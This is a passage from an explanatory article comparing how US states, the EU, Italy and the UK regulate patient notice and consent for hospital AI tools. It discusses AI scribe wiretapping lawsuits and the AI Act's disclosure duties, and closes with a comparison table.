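Permission to record for one purpose doesn't cover every other purpose. Gerke and Simon discuss *United States v. Hollern*, in which patients had signed forms that let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors on persuading patients to accept long courses of treatment, and a federal court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act. A hospital could face similar legal risk if its form mentions only note-taking while its vendor uses the audio to improve a product.

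A hospital could avoid that problem with a form that permits every use of the recording, but patients might then say less. Gerke and Simon analyse an invented case in which a patient declines a scribe because they want to ask about their use of cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The consent form promises that refusal won't affect their care. At the visit, an assistant mentions that most patients consent, and the doctor explains that she relies on the tool for her notes. The patient gives in, then tells the doctor they have no other questions, so she never hears about the drug use that may be causing their symptoms.

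### Lawsuits over scribes

In late November 2025, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego filed a proposed class action over an appointment that July. The clinic had used an AI scribe made by Abridge, and the patient learned of the recording from his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The complaint also alleges that the records falsely stated that patients had consented, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). If this is true, a consent rate calculated from such records would be close to 100% but would count patients who were never asked.

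The suit relies on California's wiretapping law. *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), an alert from the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains the claim that capturing the audio and sending it outside the organisation is enough for liability, even if no one at the vendor listens.

No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproved. A victory for the patient would establish that Sharp needed his consent to record him and didn't get it. It might not settle whether an admission form can provide that consent, because the claim is that Sharp obtained none. It would also leave the law on AI tools that read scans or issue sepsis alerts unchanged, since they don't record conversations.

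Similar suits have followed. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California in April 2026 (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, 2026). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) describes a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio mainly concerns the allegation that the hospital let its vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 2026).

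Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* recounts that an AI scribe listened to Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, a telehealth visit in March 2026. She asked for the recording, and in August a judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that she had no right to it. The AMA, which had filed a brief supporting the clinic, reports that the judge considered the audio administrative and compared it to handwritten notes.

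The ruling makes consenting to an AI scribe less attractive to patients. If other courts follow it, which they don't have to do, a patient who suspects an error in her notes may be unable to check them against the recording she allowed. The ruling does not decide whether a doctor needs permission to record.

### The European Union and Italy

The EU's AI Act contains a general duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but it covers little of the software in hospitals. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name must design any system that interacts directly with people to tell them it is AI. The system must do so clearly, by the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty covers symptom chatbots and automated telephone lines, but not software that reads scans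 or warns of sepsis, because clinicians, not patients, use it.

Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to inform people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of such a decision if it significantly affects them. Both provisions apply only to systems listed in the Act's third annex, which include those for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

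Most diagnostic software isn't on that list. It is instead high-risk because it is a regulated medical device or part of one, and the two duties don't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. A patient may therefore have a right to know about the software that decides how long she waits in the emergency department, but not about the software that reads her X-ray, even though the X-ray reading could easily matter more to her health.

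EU lawmakers have also postponed many of the Act's requirements. The duty to inform people about listed systems now applies from December 2027. The requirements for AI-enabled medical devices apply from August 2028, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The date for the duty on chatbots has not changed.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring consent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Such a decision can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 might cover autonomous prescribing, but it usually wouldn't cover software that advises a clinician. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that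 neither traditional patients' rights nor the AI Act includes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It therefore proposes interpreting Article 22, which does include one, to give patients stronger protection.

Italy imposes a broader duty. Article 7 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI in their care. It also reserves decisions on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. The right applies whether or not the patient deals with the software directly, so it seems to cover AI that reads scans or warns of sepsis. But the article doesn't require consent to the AI, set a deadline for informing patients or specify how much detail they should get. A general notice at admission might comply even if patients learn little from it.

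### Implied consent in the United Kingdom

British hospitals rely on implied consent to use patients' information in their direct care. When a general practitioner refers a patient to a specialist, the specialist reads the patient's record without asking her, because someone who accepts a referral can be expected to know that her care team will share information. The same reasoning lets a hospital run her scan through AI to help diagnose her, but it doesn't let a vendor train a product on the scan, since that isn't part of her care.

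Implied consent of this kind concerns confidentiality. Consent to treatment is a separate matter, which the UK Supreme Court addressed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. Its test of materiality resembles the one in *Canterbury*, but a British doctor must also disclose a risk that she knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. That could help a patient with unusual concerns, but the duty is still about the treatment, so, like American law, it does not easily cover AI.

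Data protection law requires British hospitals to explain how they use patients' information, which they usually do in a privacy notice. A patient can therefore find out about a hospital's use of AI if she looks for it. Some doctors already do more than the rules require. For example, some general practitioners routinely ask for consent before using an AI scribe.

The British approach is convincing only where patients would expect AI to be used in that way. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) reports interviews with seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where lung cancer services had not yet adopted AI. Participants disagreed about whether patients should have to consent explicitly, and members of the public said they trusted clinicians to decide. Thirteen volunteers can't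 show what most patients expect, but their disagreement suggests that hospitals shouldn't assume that patients expect this use of AI.

### The rules compared

The last column is a judgement about whether a hospital could meet each rule with one form signed at admission.

| Jurisdiction and rule | AI uses covered | Notice or consent | When | Is one general form enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Clinical messages that no provider has reviewed | Notice | With each message | No |
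| California, Pennsylvania and Washington, recording laws | Scribes that record conversations | Consent | Before recording | Uncertain |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Diagnosis and treatment advice | Notice | Not specified | Possibly |
| Texas, HB 149 | AI in healthcare, perhaps only if the patient interacts with it | Notice | By the first day of the service, or soon after an emergency | Probably |
| Illinois, Maine and Colorado, therapy laws | AI that records or transcribes sessions | Consent | Before use | No in Illinois, doubtful elsewhere |
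| Arizona, from 2027 | Behavioural health services that involve AI | Consent | Before the service | Doubtful |
| Louisiana and Rhode Island, scribe laws | AI that records or documents a visit | Notice | When AI is used | Possibly |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Systems that interact directly with people | Notice | By the first interaction | No, the system must inform people |
| EU, AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 | Listed systems, such as emergency triage | Notice | When the system is used | Possibly |
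| Italy, Law 132/2025 | AI in a patient's care | Notice | Not specified | Possibly |
| United Kingdom | Use of patient information in direct care | Implied consent and a privacy notice | No separate request | No form needed |

Lawmakers have mostly required only that patients be notified when AI is used in their care. They require express consent mainly when AI records a conversation or is used in therapy, and a general consent form is usually too vague or signed too early to meet that requirement. Where the law requires only notice, a general form may often be enough, because few of the rules specify how much a patient must be told about each tool.

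Unlike the *JAMA* framework, the law therefore doesn't sort tools by physical risk. A scribe whose output a doctor checks will often get more legal attention than a sepsis alert whose failure could kill someone. This is partly because legislatures restricted the recording of private conversations long before anyone sold an AI scribe, and partly because it would be hard to ask each patient about software that monitors a whole ward.

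The woman with the chest infection, who encountered four AI tools after signing one form, would be told different things in different places. In California, the hospital would need her permission for the scribe but would not have to tell her about the X-ray software, the sepsis alert or the message her doctor approved. In Texas, her doctor would have to disclose the X-ray software and probably the sepsis alert, while the scribe would require at most a notice. In Italy, she would have a right to know about all four. In Britain, she might learn of them only from a privacy notice, unless her doctor mentioned the scribe. No AI law in any of these places would let her opt out of the sepsis alert.
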